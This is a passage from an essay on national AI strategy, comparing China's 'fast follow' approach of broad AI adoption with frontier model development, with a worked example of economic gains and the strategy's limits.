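A state can also leave invention to others and concentrate on using the results. Astral Codex Ten describes this as China's "fast follow" strategy, which accepts a lag of a year or two in models while the country catches up in chips, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that China's AI Plus programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government services.

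A country with less compute can gain more from AI than the country that invents it, if it uses AI more widely. Suppose the newest model raises output by 30 percent wherever people use it, and last year's model raises it by 20 percent. If the inventing country uses the new model in a tenth of its economy, its total output rises by 3 percent. A country that uses the old model in a third of its economy gains nearly 7 percent, and it hasn't had to pay for the failed experiments behind either model. Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important part of the competition, but accepts that faster adoption could outweigh having less intelligent models.

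Using AI widely across an economy also takes compute. A shortage hurts more there than in research, because routine work doesn't suffer the diminishing returns that research does when more AI systems run in parallel. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, eases the shortage somewhat. A factory inspecting welds doesn't need a model that can do graduate-level science, and a small model that does one job well can run on a cheap chip.

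The fast-follower strategy works badly where being first decides the outcome. A government that finds a flaw in its rival's software can use it before anyone fixes it, and the rival gains little from finding the same flaw nine months later. The strategy would also fail if automated research made each lead larger than the last, since the follower would be adopting increasingly outdated technology. A fast follower also depends on other countries to keep inventing and to allow enough of the results to spread.
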